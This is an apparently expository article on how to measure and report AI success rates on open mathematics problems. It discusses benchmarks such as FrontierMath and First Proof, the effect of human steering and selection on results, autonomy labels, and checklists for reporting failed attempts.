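*OpenFrontiers* gives results for newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Its main test set has 40 problems solved in 2026 and ten that are still open. Each attempt lasts up to three hours, and two independent checkers must accept the Lean proof. Without access to the literature, the seven agents each solved between zero and seven of the 40. With live web access, they solved up to 27, but 167 of the 181 successes across all web runs came after the agent had fetched a page containing or leading to the solution. No agent solved any of the ten open problems.

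GPT-6.1 Sol's score of seven also depended on the harness. When the session ended as soon as the agent stopped, Sol solved only two problems and Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved none. Both usually gave up within minutes, so the researchers resumed the same session and told the agent how much time was left, which raised Sonnet's score to four and Sol's to seven. A score of zero can therefore mean that the model gave up early. Teams also have to report whether they prompted a model to continue, since doing so can turn a failed attempt into a successful one.

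Three easy problems with short constructions account for 44 of the 53 solutions across all the runs without live web access. The researchers also report a stricter count for each model, which leaves out problems solved before its training data ended and problems whose solution came from the same company's AI. On that count, GPT-6.1 Sol solved four of 15 problems (27%), compared with seven of 40 (18%) on the full list, but 15 problems are too few to show that Sol does better on the stricter list.

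### Four AI judges instead of Lean

Organisers can include problems that are hard to write in Lean if they let AI models judge the proofs, but the number of problems counted as solved then depends on the judge. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 82 open problems in mathematics and theoretical physics. Each model had one final submission per problem and up to 12 hours of work, with no fixed token budget. Four AI judges assessed each submission separately.

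GPT-6 Astra came first under every judge, but two judges credited it with nine solutions, one with 13 and one with 15. Its 14% score is the average of these four judgments. All four judges accepted eight of its solutions. Its margin over weaker models varied even more. Astra's count was 15 and GLM-5.3's was one when the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, also an OpenAI model, but nine and six when GLM-5.3 itself was the judge.

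As Li and colleagues point out, the judges may make the same errors, so even a unanimous verdict doesn't establish that a solution is correct. Human experts still have to check a sample before anyone can estimate how often the judges are wrong. The 14% is also of little use for estimating success in mathematics, because according to one judge, Astra solved eight of the 36 physics problems but only one of the 46 in mathematics. The mathematics problems included old conjectures such as Goldbach's, while the physics problems more often involved extending a known construction.

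Changing the setup affected which problems were solved more than how many. According to the same judge, Qwen3.8-Max solved five problems with web access and five without, but only two were the same. Each condition was run only once, so the difference may be due to web access or to chance variation between runs.

### A benchmark without percentages

Epoch AI began FrontierMath: Open Problems as a pilot with 14 problems in January 2026 and expanded it to 50 by August. Solving a problem means finding an object that a custom program can check. In one problem, the object is a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular kind of symmetry. Nobody knows such a polynomial, but a computer can quickly check a candidate. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that checking answers this way avoids the work of formalising a proof but excludes most questions that call for a general argument.

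Epoch AI runs each tested model four times on every problem, with a budget of one million output tokens per run. It doesn't publish a percentage score because it retires each problem once somebody has solved it, so later models face a shorter and probably harder list. A percentage would also be hard to interpret, since Epoch AI roughly estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems can't be solved in the required form. If 20 of the 50 problems were impossible, a model that solved 15 would have solved 30% of the list but 50% of the solvable problems. In FrontierMath Erdős, a disproof counts as a solution, so a problem isn't impossible just because its conjecture is false.

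Anyone can submit a solution, after any number of attempts. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* credits the first success to Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who had earlier worked on the Erdős problems. The problem was a 2019 conjecture by Will Brian and Paul Larson, from the lowest of the benchmark's four tiers of significance.

Companies can also buy the checking programs and test their models privately. OpenAI was the only buyer at the July launch. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which introduced the pilot, says that buyers must report any success to Epoch AI and to the mathematician who contributed the problem. It mentions no such duty for failures. It also lists the caveats that Epoch AI might attach to a solution, for instance if an overlooked paper already contained most of the solution or a company had spent a month of supercomputer time on a search. Listing these in advance makes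 it harder to find a reason to dismiss a result once it is known.

### Lean, the list, the budget and the missing models

Requiring proofs in Lean probably makes all these success rates understate the models' mathematical ability. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary language, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relies on a deep theorem that Lean's library did not contain. A system that found the same argument within a $300 budget would almost certainly have run out of money before formalising it. In October, the best system in First Proof solved nine out of ten problems in ordinary prose. Those problems were known to have short proofs, however, so the Lean requirement explains only part of the gap between that result and 2 out of 68.

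Bloom's choice of conjectures also affects the score. Seven of the 68 are about Sidon sets, sets of numbers in which every pair has a different sum, and one new idea could conceivably settle several of them. He also chose the list after AI had already solved some of the best candidates. He roughly estimates that AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before August 2026, including the unit distance conjecture. If four of these were added to the list as successes, the score would rise from 2 out of 68 (2.9%) to 6 out of 72 (8.3%). The higher figure would mix different systems, unknown budgets and unknown numbers of attempts, but it shows how much the score can depend on when the list was made.

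Which successes count depends on the budget. Four of Astra's 14 successful runs cost more than $300, and these include every solution to Problems 1, 548 and 571. A dollar limit also allows different models different amounts of work. Astra's prices were about twice Sol's, so it could use only about half as many tokens for the same money. If prices fall, a later model's score may rise partly because $300 buys it a longer attempt. Comparing models at equal cost is right for someone deciding which system to pay for, but a limit in tokens or hours would better measure how much the models themselves had improved.

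The strongest models are often missing from these benchmarks, because companies don't have to give outsiders access to them. Astra was an exception, since Epoch AI tested it before release. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, and many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which of the 68 its internal model tried, how often or at what cost, so its solutions can't be turned into a score comparable with Astra's 3%. The solutions will also make the list less useful for testing later models, which may have been trained on them. No model that Epoch AI had evaluated by 29 October had a published training cutoff later than June, and the first solution appeared after that. For models trained on later data, Epoch AI can drop the conjectures solved before their cutoff and compare all models on the rest.

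## How much humans steered the AI

Nobody could help the model once an attempt at FrontierMath Erdős began. Most AI results that reach the public were produced under looser conditions, where people can contribute at several points between the open problem and the finished proof. Each contribution can turn a failure into a success.

| What a person does | How it raises the apparent success rate |
|---|---|
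| Chooses the problem | Avoids problems the system would probably fail on |
| Rewords the problem | Removes an ambiguity, or states a version the system handles better |
| Supplies references or a strategy | Shortens the search for the main idea |
| Asks for a retry | Adds an attempt that the published account may not count |
| Chooses among outputs | Keeps the wrong ones out of sight |
| Points out an error | Stops the system from settling on a wrong proof, and may show it where to look |
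| Repairs or rewrites the proof | Turns a nearly correct argument into a correct one |

Even a short hint can save a lot of work. By Timothy Gowers's speculative measure of difficulty, a hint of k bits can replace a search through 2^k possibilities. Someone who tells a model which of eight strategies looks most promising gives it three bits and may cut its search to an eighth. Saying "that's wrong" also helps, because many models can't reliably tell their correct proofs from their incorrect ones. If an expert keeps saying it until the proof is right, the model has succeeded within several attempts, though the published account may describe a single conversation.

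Choosing among outputs is both steering and selection. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of proving a lemma in one attempt, and an expert reads five independent attempts and always recognises a correct one. The expert will have a correct proof to submit 67% of the time, compared with 20% if they picked an attempt at random. The expert raises the success rate without giving the system any mathematics. This is selection because readers don't see the four rejected outputs. It is also steering because the choice depends on knowledge that the system may not have.

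Steering can also hurt the AI's chances of success. Nearly every specialist believed the unit distance conjecture, which turned out to be false, so an expert guiding the model would probably have told it to look for a proof.

### First Proof's first batch, February 2026

The first batch of First Proof shows how hard it is to work out afterwards what people contributed. In *First Proof*, published on 5 February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posed ten questions from their own unpublished research. Each had a human proof of about five pages or less, which they kept encrypted until the night of 13 February. They wanted to know how well AI systems answer research questions without an expert involved, and their website said that an AI should not rely on people for "any mathematical idea or content". But they called the batch an experiment rather than a benchmark. They specified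 no grading scheme and asked only that participants "ideally" share complete transcripts. Abouzaid and colleagues later wrote that they had enforced no rules.

In their own tests, the organisers gave public models such as GPT-5.2 Pro one attempt at each question, with no follow-up or rerun. They expected that a conversation would have produced better answers. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the models produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only those for Problems 9 and 10 were correct.

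OpenAI took part with an internal model that was still in training. James Lee, a researcher at the company, tried it on the problems over a weekend, and it solved Problems 9 and 10. As training continued, it solved at least three more by the company's estimate, including Problem 6 and, two days later, Problem 4. The ten published attempts therefore came from successive versions of the model, and their combined score isn't the score of any single version. Later versions could also retry problems that earlier ones had failed to solve.

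OpenAI described the human supervision as limited. Its staff suggested retries, asked for clearer proofs after expert feedback and, for some problems, picked the best of a few attempts. They also passed text back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style. The company admitted that this "fast sprint" was not as clean as a properly controlled evaluation.

On its page, OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts it meant by "a few", which problems had expert feedback, or what the experts said. The company later added an appendix of prompts meant to simulate the manual interactions, but these can't replace a transcript of the originals. The Stack reports that the researchers had not kept clear records, so perhaps nobody can now reconstruct the number of attempts.

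Within a week, OpenAI revised the number of proofs it believed correct. When the company posted its attempts on 14 February, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six of the ten had a high chance of being correct. Mathematicians soon found a flaw in the proof for Problem 2. By 20 February OpenAI had withdrawn its support for that proof and said that at least five were correct (Problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10), with several others still under review. The later consensus was also five. Experts had therefore helped with both the proofs and the count. If OpenAI alone had judged the proofs, its reported success rate would have stayed at 60% instead of falling to 50%.

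How much the experts' feedback mattered depends on what they said. A request to explain a step might contain no mathematics, or it might show the model exactly where its argument fails. OpenAI wrote that an academic department in the right fields could conceivably solve many of the ten problems within a week. People with that much knowledge can give the model substantial hints without meaning to.

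Lee also said that many on the team knew the fields that Problems 4 and 6 came from. These are the two problems that OpenAI solved and Google DeepMind didn't. The team's expertise may explain the difference, since it could have helped them make suggestions to the model or choose better among its outputs. But researchers at the software company Cursor also presented a proof of Problem 6, which they said an AI had generated autonomously, and experts seem to have accepted it. So Problem 6, at least, did not require human guidance, even if OpenAI's model received some.

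### Google DeepMind's protocol

Google DeepMind's team interpreted the same vague rules more strictly. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) say in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that they pasted the problem statements unchanged into two versions of their agent, Aletheia. They then used a prewritten prompt to have Gemini check each answer and turn it into a paper. People read only the final outputs and never replied to the model, even to ask for clarification.

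| Problem | OpenAI's chosen attempt | Aletheia A | Aletheia B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | not established | no answer | no answer |
| 2 | wrong | correct | correct |
| 4 | probably correct | no answer | no answer |
| 5 | probably correct | correct | misread the question |
| 6 | probably correct | no answer | no answer |
| 7 | not established | seriously flawed | correct |
| 8 | not established | inadequate | correct, by majority |
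| 9 | probably correct | correct | correct |
| 10 | probably correct | correct | correct |
| **Correct** | 5 | 4 | 5 |

DeepMind reported six problems solved, more than either version solved alone. The team had chosen a preferred solution for each problem and acknowledged using its own expertise to do so. A random choice between the two versions would have given 4.5 correct answers on average, so human selection added up to 1.5 correct answers out of ten, even under a protocol with no human intervention in writing the proofs. Feng and colleagues thought the rules allowed experts to choose the best of many attempts, but called the resulting advantage "potentially huge" and unrelated to what the AI can do. Readers can remove this advantage from DeepMind's result because the team published the verdicts for both versions, but they can't do the same with OpenAI's account.

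On Problem 8, five of seven experts accepted Aletheia's proof and two considered it incomplete. None found an error, but most thought some steps were vague. OpenAI's staff could ask their model to expand such steps, but DeepMind's team had ruled this out. Asking Aletheia to clarify them might have satisfied all seven experts, or it might have exposed a real gap.

Feng and colleagues were also wary of calling such exchanges autonomous. They thought the label might be fair if the full transcript was public and observers agreed that the human had contributed no mathematical ideas. But at this level only an expert would notice which point needs explaining, so an expert would still be involved.

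DeepMind emailed its solutions to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline, which rules out copying from the official answers. The published results could still be a selection from Google's attempts. The team said that its study did not represent Google's collective efforts on First Proof, so other groups in the company may have tried the problems without publishing their results.

Between them, the two companies solved eight of the ten problems. Public efforts had solved three, including the two from the organisers' own tests. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* listed better unreleased models, better harnesses and undisclosed help from mathematicians as possible reasons for the gap. If DeepMind followed its protocol, human help can't explain most of the gap, since Aletheia B solved five problems by itself. How much human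 help contributed to OpenAI's results remains an open question. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, asked how anyone could judge "how much is human and how much is AI" once people were involved. For the second batch, the organisers avoided this problem by running every system themselves.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. By October, a public model was solving seven of ten comparable problems in a single call, with no human help.

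### Labels for autonomy

DeepMind had meanwhile proposed a way to record how much humans and AI each contributed to a result. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, its main paper on Aletheia, sorts results into three levels of autonomy. At Level H, people produce the core mathematics and the AI plays a minor part. At Level C, both contribute something essential, and at Level A, the AI produces the core mathematics without essential human intervention. A separate scale rates a result's significance from 0 (negligible novelty) to 4 (a landmark breakthrough).

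The paper also introduces "human-AI interaction cards", which list in order what the humans and the AI each contributed. In the very short card for a paper on eigenweights, certain constants in arithmetic geometry, a person asked for the constants in three families of cases, one after another, and Aletheia answered correctly each time. DeepMind rates this paper A2, meaning autonomous and publishable. For a paper on independent sets in networks, rated C2, Aletheia outlined a proof with several key ideas, and two mathematicians worked out the details, replacing some of its arguments with simpler ones. An announcement could describe either result as a theorem proved with Aletheia.

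People wrote the final versions of all these papers, starting from Aletheia's outputs. The mathematicians involved believed that only a person can be accountable for a paper, including its citations. Level A therefore describes only where the mathematics came from. DeepMind also gives Level A to its new solutions to Erdős problems, although people corrected minor inaccuracies in some of them. A stricter test, such as checking the proofs in Lean, would have counted an inaccurate proof as a failure.

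A card describes one success but doesn't show how rare it was. The eigenweights project began when an earlier model solved a special case on an internal benchmark, after other models had failed. The mathematicians liked its solution better than their own, which encouraged them to give Aletheia the general problem. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* reports that three of the papers grew out of such lucky outcomes in a wider benchmarking effort, and that the AI made no progress by itself on most of those problems. It adds that a good intuition for what the system can do may be important for finding the successes. That intuition is a human contribution, and it comes before the card's record begins.

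Descriptions of the same work can differ. In their First Proof paper, Feng and colleagues report that two colleagues solved Problem 10 by "manually orchestrating" the public Gemini 3 Deep Think model, sampling its outputs and joining the best ones together. Feng and colleagues say this was not strictly autonomous. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* credits the same two people with observing that the model could solve Problem 10 "out of the box". If both papers mean the same effort, the second leaves out the human work.

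Erdős Problem 728 is a similar case. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), a write-up of the Lean proof, says that AI resolved the problem fully autonomously. The Decoder quotes Terence Tao as saying, more cautiously, that AI did so "more or less autonomously" after some initial feedback. GPT-5.2 Pro had proved a tightened version of the question, and a second AI system, Aristotle, corrected minor errors while translating the proof into Lean. Aristotle's corrections don't count against full autonomy because an AI made them, but the feedback does unless it was trivial.

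Other researchers use different scales, so the meaning of "highly autonomous" depends on which scale the writer has in mind. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to working with AI agents, sets its highest level of autonomy where a person supplies the goals, promising directions and failed strategies, then periodically inspects the work and changes its priorities. DeepMind would presumably class many such projects as Level C. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) has six levels and reserves the highest for systems that find important problems by themselves. On that scale, an AI that proves a famous conjecture from one prompt may only be at Level 1, because a person set it a single bounded task.

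DeepMind's paper also warns that exaggeration comes from mathematicians as well as AI companies. Mathematicians have a "somewhat perverse incentive" to overstate the AI's part in their own work, because doing so brings far more publicity.

### One agent and one prompt

OpenAI described its October 2026 release much more simply than its February attempts. Dent reports that OpenAI said most of the 372 results came from a single prompt to a single agent, while Slashdot reports "almost all". "Most" could mean as few as 187 results, which would leave 185 produced in some other way.

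If the description is accurate and there was only one prompt, nobody could have pointed out an error, suggested a second strategy or asked for a clarification during a run. The computing figures support the description to some extent. Leech and colleagues point out that an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking per result is too little for the swarms of 10,000 agents that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem. However, low computing use doesn't show how much mathematics was in the prompt, which can contain anything from a bare conjecture to a page of references and a plan for the proof.

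OpenAI released Lean files, computing estimates and statistics on attempted problems as evidence, but these don't show who had the ideas. The prompts and reasoning summaries for ten results are directly relevant to human steering. However, Leech and colleagues object to OpenAI calling the summaries "reasoning traces" because the summaries are compressed accounts of the model's attempts. A summary may leave out the false starts that would show how close the model came to failing.

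The one-prompt description also applies only to how the model found the results. People still chose the problems and decided what to release. OpenAI had said that people prepared the manuscripts for its August results with the model's help. OpenAI also says it did not use its standard procedure for the most celebrated October result, the theorem on the zeta function, so that result may not have come from one prompt.

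OpenAI admitted in February to several kinds of steering, and had no clear record of them. In October it described almost no steering and released enough material for readers to check the prompts behind ten results.

### Why autonomous solutions tended to be simpler

In January 2026 Tao noticed that the more of the work AI did on an Erdős problem, the simpler the solution tended to be, The Decoder reported. On harder problems, people usually worked out the overall strategy and the model did calculations or parts of the proof. Tao thought the pattern was partly a selection effect, so it does not necessarily mean that AI without guidance can do only simple mathematics. Autonomous systems can try hundreds of problems at little cost, so people use them on the many obscure ones, a lot of which have straightforward solutions.

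The problems solved with human guidance could be harder than those solved autonomously simply because mathematicians choose harder problems to work on. Suppose, as an invented example, that a system solves 10% of easy problems and 1% of hard ones, with or without guidance. A team runs it unattended on 100 easy and 500 hard problems, and it solves ten easy ones and five hard ones. Mathematicians guide the same system on 300 hard problems, because they don't want to spend their time on easy ones, and they solve three. Two-thirds of the problems solved autonomously are easy, but all those solved with guidance are hard. A reader would probably credit the guidance for this difference.

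DeepMind's classification of its own results has the same bias. DeepMind rates three of its five new autonomous results as having negligible novelty, one as having minor novelty and one as publishable. It rates all four of its papers in which humans played an essential or dominant part as publishable. But the team reported every Erdős problem its agent solved, however minor, whereas mathematicians would be unlikely to write up a collaboration that had produced something negligible.

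Tao said "partly", and human strategy probably helped on the harder problems at the time. That pattern has since weakened. The model that disproved the unit distance conjecture in May produced the whole argument in one response. Leech and colleagues rate at least three of the October results as Fields Medal level. At least one of those three, the zeta function theorem, needed more than the standard procedure, so the hardest problems may still get some kind of special treatment.

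### Success with an expert's help

Many mathematicians would say that efforts to remove the human are irrelevant to them. They plan to work with the AI and want to know whether it will help them prove more theorems, so they see no reason to withhold useful hints. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a Gemini-based workspace built on this view. A coordinating agent divides a project among parallel lines of work, and the mathematician directs them as they go instead of waiting for a finished proof. *The Agentic Researcher* likewise treats human course corrections as a normal part of the method rather than a sign of failure.

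This view is right about what most mathematicians need. If a test's rules don't allow a ten-second correction, the result can be recorded as a failure where a mathematician using the AI would have had a proof. Even the First Proof organisers listed the role of AI in mathematicians' everyday work among their main goals. Jiang and colleagues therefore propose evaluating the whole workflow, including the human interventions, instead of the model alone.

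The success rate for human-guided AI also has to account for failed attempts and the time people spent on every attempt. Ernest Ryu needed about 12 hours with ChatGPT to prove a simplified version of his result. If four other mathematicians had each spent 12 hours on a similar question and made no progress, the five would have spent 60 hours in total for one success. The four would have had little reason to report their failures.

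Suppose a mathematician uses AI on ten lemmas. She proves six of them in five hours each and gives up on the other four after 12 hours each, much of it spent finding errors in wrong proofs. That is 78 hours in total, or 13 for each lemma proved. If she would have needed ten hours per lemma working alone, the AI has slowed her down, but a reader told only about the six successes would think it had halved her work. Daniel Litt said of the first batch of First Proof that the models had solved perhaps eight problems between them but had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage", at least some of which people had to read. DeepMind suspects that many researchers would accept a system that solves fewer problems if more of its answers were right, which makes sense when the expert's time is the main constraint.

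The success rate of a guided model also depends on the skill of the person guiding it. A specialist may need two hours to guide a model to a proof that a graduate student could not get from it in two weeks. A company that measures this rate with its own best mathematicians will therefore get a higher figure than most customers can expect.

### An experiment that would separate the contributions

Researchers could measure how much each kind of help contributes by running the same model on the same list of problems, varying the help but not the amount of computing. Outsiders would choose the problems and fix the wording beforehand. Referees would grade the proofs without knowing what help the model had received.

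| Condition | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| 1. The system makes five attempts and picks one itself | Starting point |
| 2. An expert picks from the same five outputs | 2 against 1: human choice among outputs |
| 3. An expert can reply, but only with "try again" or "explain this step" | 3 against 2: retries and pointing at weak steps |
| 4. An expert can say anything | 4 against 3: human mathematical ideas |
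| 5. An expert works without AI for the same number of hours | 4 against 5: what the AI adds for that expert |

Referees could also grade each proof before and after the expert rewrites it, to measure the effect of the rewriting. No expert should see the same problem under two conditions, because an expert who had already read a good proof would give better hints the second time. The researchers would record how many hours the experts spent on every problem, including the unsolved ones.

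Ten problems would be far too few. The researchers would need nearly 100 problems in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% by the usual statistical standard. They would need somewhat fewer where two conditions can share the same problems. The experts' time would probably cost more than the computing.

OpenAI has tried a small part of such an experiment. After First Proof, its researchers developed a technique to replace their manual interactions with the model, and said it would give similar results. If automatic prompts work as well, the researchers' replies probably contained little mathematics. But The Stack reports that they had tested the technique on only one proof. Even if that test succeeded, a single success is compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with a technique that works only 5% of the time.

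## What to report so that a success rate can be computed

A team can prevent most of the distortions described so far by setting its plan before the run and publishing every outcome. The plan defines which problems and attempts count in the denominator, so the team can't drop failures later.

### Before the run

| What the team fixes in advance | Distortion this prevents |
|---|---|
| The list of problems, with a date | Dropping problems because the system failed on them |
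| How it drew the list | Applying a rate for promising problems to ordinary ones |
| The budget per attempt and the number of attempts | Passing off a solved-within-k rate as a single-attempt rate |
| The stopping rule | Ending the count just after a success |
| The definition of success | Changing what counts after reading the proofs |

A team that doesn't want competitors to see its list can seal it by publishing a hash, a short code that a standard program calculates from the file. The team releases the file after the run, and anyone can then recalculate the hash, which would be different if even one letter had changed. The team could still cheat by sealing ten lists and opening only the one with the best results. A public registry of all the lists each team has sealed would expose this.

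A team can estimate its system's success rate on all the open problems on Bloom's site by testing it on a random sample of them, but not by testing it on a hand-picked list. The team should also report which problems it tried while developing the system, since it may have learned which ones to avoid.

A report has to state the rule for stopping each attempt and the rule for stopping the whole campaign. If the system makes three attempts at every problem, even after solving it, readers can calculate both the single-attempt success rate and the share of problems solved within three attempts. If it stops once it solves a problem, readers also need to know which attempt succeeded.

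The definition of success should specify how to count a result if the system disproves the statement, proves a weaker version, exploits a badly worded question or finds a solution that turns out to be in an old paper. It should also cover technical faults, such as the server errors that caused ProofCouncil to lose an answer in First Proof's June test. The organisers of that test, Abouzaid and colleagues, had contributors write down how novel and difficult each problem was before any system was formally tested on it. This is useful because once a machine has solved a problem, people tend to think it was easy.

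Other sciences call this advance commitment preregistration. In *Reproducibility*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) recommend it for AI research, where they found that conferences and journals did not require it. Psychologists use it mainly to distinguish predictions from explanations devised after seeing the data, whereas its main use in a mathematics campaign is to fix the denominator of the success rate. Researchers who have preregistered studies report more stress and longer projects, but on balance they recommend it.

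### After the run

| What the team publishes | Distortion this prevents |
|---|---|
| Every problem tried, solved or not | Reporting bias |
| Attempts and successes for each problem | Hiding retries |
| Outputs discarded at each filter | Judging the system by its best outputs |
| Total cost, including failures | Quoting the price of the winning run as the price of a solution |
| Human interventions | Crediting the system with people's mathematics |
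| Partial results, counted separately | Presenting progress on a problem as a solution |

The most useful format is a table with one row per problem, listing the number of attempts and successes. Overall totals are not enough, because 20 successes in 600 attempts could mean 20 problems solved once each or seven problems solved about three times each. With the counts for each problem, readers can use the estimator of Chen and colleagues to calculate pass@k for any k up to the number of attempts per problem.

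Failed runs can use many more tokens than successful ones. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) reanalysed public logs from teams of AI agents and found that the median failed run used 78,523 tokens, compared with 11,586 for the median successful run.

Masters and colleagues also audited 50 popular code repositories for training and testing AI agents, checking what the software did when a model call crashed, a grader failed or an output made no sense. None of the 50 reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the main score. The audit has 51 entries because one repository handled failures in two ways. In 31 entries the software dropped failures without any visible count, in 11 it silently absorbed them into the score, and in nine it logged them but did not show them with the score.

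The repositories cover agents in general, so the audit doesn't show that any particular mathematics campaign hid its failures. But a team may leave failures out without meaning to, because its software never counted them.

How software treats missing outputs can also change a comparison. Masters and colleagues give an example from SWE-bench Verified, a test with 500 programming tasks. Of two systems built on GPT-4o, one submitted nothing on 50 tasks and the other submitted nothing on four. Their scores differ by 15.6 percentage points if missing answers count as failures, but by 13.3 points if they are excluded. In another test, the success rate is 34.2% if success means beating the median competitor, but 13.3% if it means winning a gold medal.

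Masters and colleagues propose that researchers publish a "rollout card" with each score. It contains the full record of the runs, the rule used to score them, and a "drops manifest" listing what the score or the published record leaves out. Readers can then answer questions that the original team did not ask. For example, when they examined logs of an older system, COPRA, attempting olympiad-style problems, Masters and colleagues found that all 44 single-step attempts succeeded, compared with 74 of the other 864 (8.6%). A user setting a budget would want to know this, although long searches may fail simply because the problems are harder. Masters and colleagues acknowledge that the cards don't prevent selective reporting, since a team can still publish cards only for the runs it likes.

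### Refereeing a sample of the discards

Referees can estimate how many correct proofs a filter missed by reading a random sample of the rejected outputs, since reading all of them would defeat the purpose of filtering.

Suppose a filter passes 50 outputs and rejects 400. Referees find 20 correct proofs among the 50. They also read 40 of the rejected outputs, drawn at random, and find two correct proofs, or 5%. Since 5% of 400 is 20, the filter probably rejected about 20 correct proofs. The system's success rate per output is then about 9% (40 out of 450), compared with 4% (20 out of 450) if only the correct proofs that passed the filter are counted.

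The estimate is rough because it depends on only two proofs. At the usual 95% confidence level, the 400 rejected outputs could contain from 3 to 65 correct ones. If the referees read five times as many outputs, 200 in all, and found ten correct, the estimate would still be 20 but the range would narrow to 13–31.

Someone outside the team should draw the sample of discarded outputs, and the referees should receive it mixed with the outputs that passed, because they may expect a proof to be wrong if they know it was rejected. The estimate counts outputs rather than problems, so a correct proof that was wrongly discarded raises the single-attempt success rate, but it doesn't raise the number of problems solved if another attempt solved the same problem.

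### Verification

A report should say which statements somebody checked, because a result often contains several. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a family of papers in OpenAI's October release that prove bounds on the volumes of convex shapes. The Lean files cover selected bounds for the shapes but not the papers' related inequalities for functions, so labelling the whole family "formally verified" would hide these omissions.

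The report should also say how the team used Lean. Jiang and colleagues cite tests in which compiling a file and scanning its text missed hidden unproved assumptions that a stricter kernel check can reveal. The formal statements also need checking. An audit of five collections of Lean problems found 398 issues that a computer could confirm, including false statements and vacuously true theorems.

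If people referee the proofs, readers need to know how many specialists read each one, who chose them, whether they knew which system had written it, and what they were told about how the proofs were selected. A referee who receives the most convincing of 200 outputs should look harder for a hidden mistake than one who receives a random output. The team can tell referees how it filters outputs in general without telling them how a particular proof did in the filtering.

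Finally, a count of correct proofs needs a date and a list of later corrections. OpenAI keeps such a history in the repository for its October release.

### Existing recommendations

Jiang and colleagues include a seven-part checklist in their survey. They ask teams to complete every item or mark it as not applicable.

| Item | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| Target | The exact problem, any formal version, and known differences between them |
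| Verification | What was checked, with which software, axioms and trusted components |
| Workflow and resources | Models, prompts, tools, computing, stopping rules and search budgets |
| Outcome accounting | Problems attempted, failed or excluded branches, checker rejections, and the denominator of any total |
| Artifacts | Where to find the code, logs, data and proofs, and what is missing |
| Human contribution | Interventions, selection, corrections, writing, and who takes responsibility |
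| Originality and review | Literature searches, expert reviews, priority claims and unresolved objections |

Outcome accounting is the most important checklist item for computing a success rate. Jiang and colleagues list it separately because excluded runs affect the evaluation, its cost and whether anyone can reproduce it. "Attempted targets" gives the number of problems, and "checker rejections" gives the output of the first filter. The item doesn't explicitly include the number of attempts at each problem, and the checklist doesn't cover when the team finalized its list of problems or whether anyone checked a sample of the discards. A team could therefore complete all seven items and still have dropped its hardest problems halfway through.

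The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which covers far more than reporting, grew out of a September 2025 conference in Leiden and has been endorsed by the International Mathematical Union. It calls on mathematicians to disclose their use of automated tools, including language models and proof assistants, and to add a "Tool and computational resource disclosure" section to their papers. Its working group expects the form of this section to evolve. The declaration also recommends open-science practices and, where feasible, formal proofs. It criticises companies for announcing results in press releases or blog posts without the information needed to evaluate them.

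The declaration does not recommend counting failed attempts. An author who tried 40 problems and solved one could fully follow the disclosure recommendation by describing the tools and computing used for that one solution. Readers would learn how the author got the result, but not how often the approach works.

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), an independent panel at the Institute for Advanced Study, asked for reports of failures. It drew up its guidelines after OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced on 21 September that a new model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. OpenAI consulted the guidelines in October.

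AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks companies to name the model behind each result and to publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It also asks companies that release many results at once to explain how they chose the problems and to report how many others "of comparable difficulty" their models failed to solve. A company could leave out a failed problem by calling it harder than the solved ones, so counting every failure and describing the difficulty separately would be safer.

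### A model report

Suppose a company publishes this announcement:

> Our AI system has solved nine open problems in combinatorics, some of them more than 40 years old. Independent specialists have confirmed every proof. The successful runs cost $38 on average, and nobody helped the system while it worked.

Every sentence is true, but readers can't calculate a success rate from them. The company should publish this table with the announcement:

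| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| List | 200 problems, drawn at random on 1 March from the 800 on the public list; hash published on 2 March |
| Attempts | Three independent attempts at each problem, whatever the outcome; each ends after $100 or 24 hours |
| Success | A proof or disproof of the whole statement; crashes count as failures |
| Outcomes of the 600 attempts | 12 crashed, 408 ended without a claimed solution, 180 ended with one |
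| Model checker | Rejected 120 of the 180 and passed 60 |
| Staff mathematicians | Rejected 24 of the 60 and passed 36 |
| Referees | Of the 36, found 20 full solutions, 6 partial results and 10 wrong proofs |
| Sample of discards | 36 of the 144 rejected outputs, drawn at random; one was a full solution, to a problem already solved by another attempt |
| Problems fully solved | 12: three in all three attempts, two in two attempts, seven in one attempt |
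| Problems partly solved | 5 others |
| Earlier literature | Solutions to 3 of the 12 already in print |
| Human help | Staff reworded 14 of the 200 statements before the run, including 2 of the 12 solved; no help during attempts |
| Verification | Two referees per output, who didn't know which outputs had passed the filters; Lean proofs for 4 of the 9 new solutions |
| Cost | $50,000 for computing; 336 hours of reading by staff and referees, at $100 an hour |
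| Corrections by 1 June | One proof repaired, none withdrawn |

Readers can now calculate the rate that answers their own question:

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How often does one attempt succeed? | 20 / 600 | 3.3% |
| How often, allowing for proofs the filters missed? | about 24 / 600 | 4.0% |
| How many problems does the system solve within two attempts? | (3 + 2 + 7 × 2/3) / 200 | 4.8% |
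| Within three attempts? | 12 / 200 | 6.0% |
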